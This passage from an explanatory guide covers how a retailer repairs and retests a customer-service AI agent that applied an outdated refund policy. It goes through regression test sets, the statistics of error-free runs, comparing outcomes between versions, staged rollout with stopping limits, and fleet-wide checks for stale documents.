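The retailer can replace the document in minutes, and may already have done so in an emergency rollback. But copies of the old terms may remain elsewhere. Open sessions still contain version 6, so the retailer should restart them or hand them to staff. Stored notes may list a customer's return period as ended, and a help page may still show the 14-day limit.

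The engineer also has to find out why agent 17 loaded an old document. If a nightly job copied it from an archive folder, the same job could copy it back the next night.

### Testing the repair on the right cases

Next, the retailer tests the repaired agent on the contacts that failed, a test set that stays the same from one change to the next, and new cases that were not used in the repair.

The repaired agent must pass the contacts it failed before, but this proves little, because the engineer designed the repair to pass them. Suppose the engineer had added the instruction "never refund a delivery charge". All 80 contacts with a wrongly refunded charge would pass. But the customer whose boot split would get back €90 instead of €95, because the retailer does refund delivery when goods are faulty. Only a test that includes faulty goods would reveal the mistake.

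The standing set should cover all of the agent's regular work and its past faults. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the model, the prompts, the search method or a large part of the documents changes. But engineers get to know these cases over time and may adjust the agent to suit them. Fresh cases guard against this, especially if someone who did not work on the repair writes them or draws them from recent contacts.

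*CASPER* (2026) favours judging results in groups of closely related cases. One failure may be chance, while an average over the whole set can hide a serious problem. If a repair corrects 20 answers about refunds but makes all 10 answers about faulty goods wrong, the total still improves.

### What a clean test shows

The formula for test contacts also applies to a repaired agent. At an error rate of 2%, the chance of 149 independent contacts without an error is

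0.98^149 = 4.9%

An agent with an error rate of 2% or more would have less than a 5% chance of handling 149 contacts without an error, so an error-free run of that length supports a rate below 2% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.5% takes 598 error-free contacts. If one error occurs, the operator needs 236 contacts instead of 149 to support the 2% claim, and must have planned for that possibility before starting.

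The retailer shouldn't require zero errors on ordinary contacts. Its healthy agents make serious errors in 2% of them, so a properly repaired agent would fail the 149-contact test about 95% of the time. The retailer should instead judge the agent against its normal error rate, for example by requiring fewer than 20 errors in 500 ordinary contacts.

Requiring a run with no errors is a better standard for simple questions about the refund terms, which a healthy agent should almost always answer correctly. Even there, an agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong has a 14% chance of failing the 149-contact test and a 45% chance of failing the 598-contact test.

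As with test contacts, a clean run is weaker evidence if the contacts are alike or the grader misses errors. If the grader catches only 80% of errors, the number of contacts needed rises from 149 to 186. Adjusting the agent and starting again after each failure is also misleading. If the error rate stays at 2% despite the changes, 20 attempts still have about a 64% chance of producing at least one clean run.

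The retailer's judge would be no use here. It wrongly flags 5% of good contacts, so it would almost never report a clean run. Code that checks an amount or a date is more suitable.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Error rates alone can hide changes. A new version that corrects 15 contacts and breaks 15 others has the same error rate as the old one. Abbas and colleagues suggest also measuring how often the outcome changes:

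share changed = requests with a different type of outcome / requests compared

The types might be "pays a refund", "refuses a refund", "answers a question" and "hands over to a person". A high share isn't necessarily bad, since a repair is meant to change some outcomes. The measure gives the operator a list of requests to examine.

Suppose the retailer replays 500 contacts from one faulty day with the old and new policies, and the new policy corrects 20 errors. Eight refusals become payments, so the outcome type changes in 1.6% of contacts. Eight other customers still get refunds, but without the delivery charge, and four still get answers, but with the right return period. The measure misses these 12 corrections because their outcome types stay the same. It would also miss new errors of the same kinds.

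Comparing the amounts paid would reveal eight more. To find the last four, somebody would have to read the replies or write code that extracts the number of days from them. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend also scoring the answers for correctness.

Some outcomes will also change by chance. The retailer can measure how many by running the old version twice. If 2% of outcomes differ between those two runs, a 1.6% difference between the old and new versions isn't, on its own, evidence that the new version behaves differently. The retailer can learn more by reading the contacts whose outcomes changed. Eight changes from refusal to payment, all for returns between day 15 and day 30, are what the new policy should produce. Five injury complaints that used to go to a person and no longer do would be a reason to stop.

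### Releasing the agent in stages

Before each stage, the retailer should decide what result it needs to continue. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that ends every round of tests by deciding whether to release the version, hold it, or go back to the previous one. Over four weeks of trials, the system marked two versions for rollback, and further analysis confirmed that both were severe regressions.

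Suppose an employee has been handling agent 17's 50 daily refund requests. For two days, the software sends ten randomly chosen requests a day back to the agent, and the employee checks each one. The software should randomly assign each customer to either the agent or the employee, so that nobody moves between them during a request.

In 20 refund contacts, a healthy agent makes about two serious errors, and agent 17 with the old policy would make about ten. If the retailer stops the agent at the seventh serious error, it has a 95% chance of catching a repair that hasn't worked and only a 0.4% chance of stopping a healthy agent.

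The agent then takes half the refund requests for two days, or about 50 contacts. The retailer stops the trial if the agent makes 13 errors, a limit that gives a 78% chance of catching a smaller fault that raises the refund error rate from 11% to 30%. If the agent stays below that limit, it then takes all refund requests. The retailer should avoid other changes to the agent during these four days, because it wouldn't know which change had caused any new errors.

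The retailer could monitor the repaired agent more closely for 30 days, the length of the return period, because some customers will discover a wrong answer only when they try to send something back. During that time, the retailer could grade every refund contact. Making the agent's CUSUM more sensitive would shorten the detection delay only slightly.

### Checking other agents and recording the cause

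The retailer should search the whole fleet's traces for version 6 and also look for other problems with the same cause. If a nightly job copied one document from the archive, it may also have copied an old delivery policy to agent 23. Comparing every document in use with a list of current policies would reveal this before a customer asks about delivery.

That comparison is worth running every day because it runs as ordinary code, costs almost nothing, and could have caught agent 17's fault before the first wrong refund. Test contacts are still necessary, because the search can miss the right document even when it is in the store.

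The retailer should record the fault, its cause, the first and last affected contacts, the repair, and the test that would now detect the fault. An entry such as "The nightly job copied policies from the archive without checking their dates" would help the next engineer more than "Agent 17 gave wrong refund answers," because it identifies something to test on all 40 agents.

Adding all 200 failed contacts to the standing test set would mostly repeat the same few questions. About 20 would be enough if they cover both sides of the 14-day and 30-day limits, delivery charges on unwanted and faulty goods, and customers who ask about the terms before returning anything. Each test needs to record which version of the policy its expected answer is based on. When the retailer next changes its refund terms, somebody has to update those answers, or agents that apply the new policy correctly will fail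 the tests.
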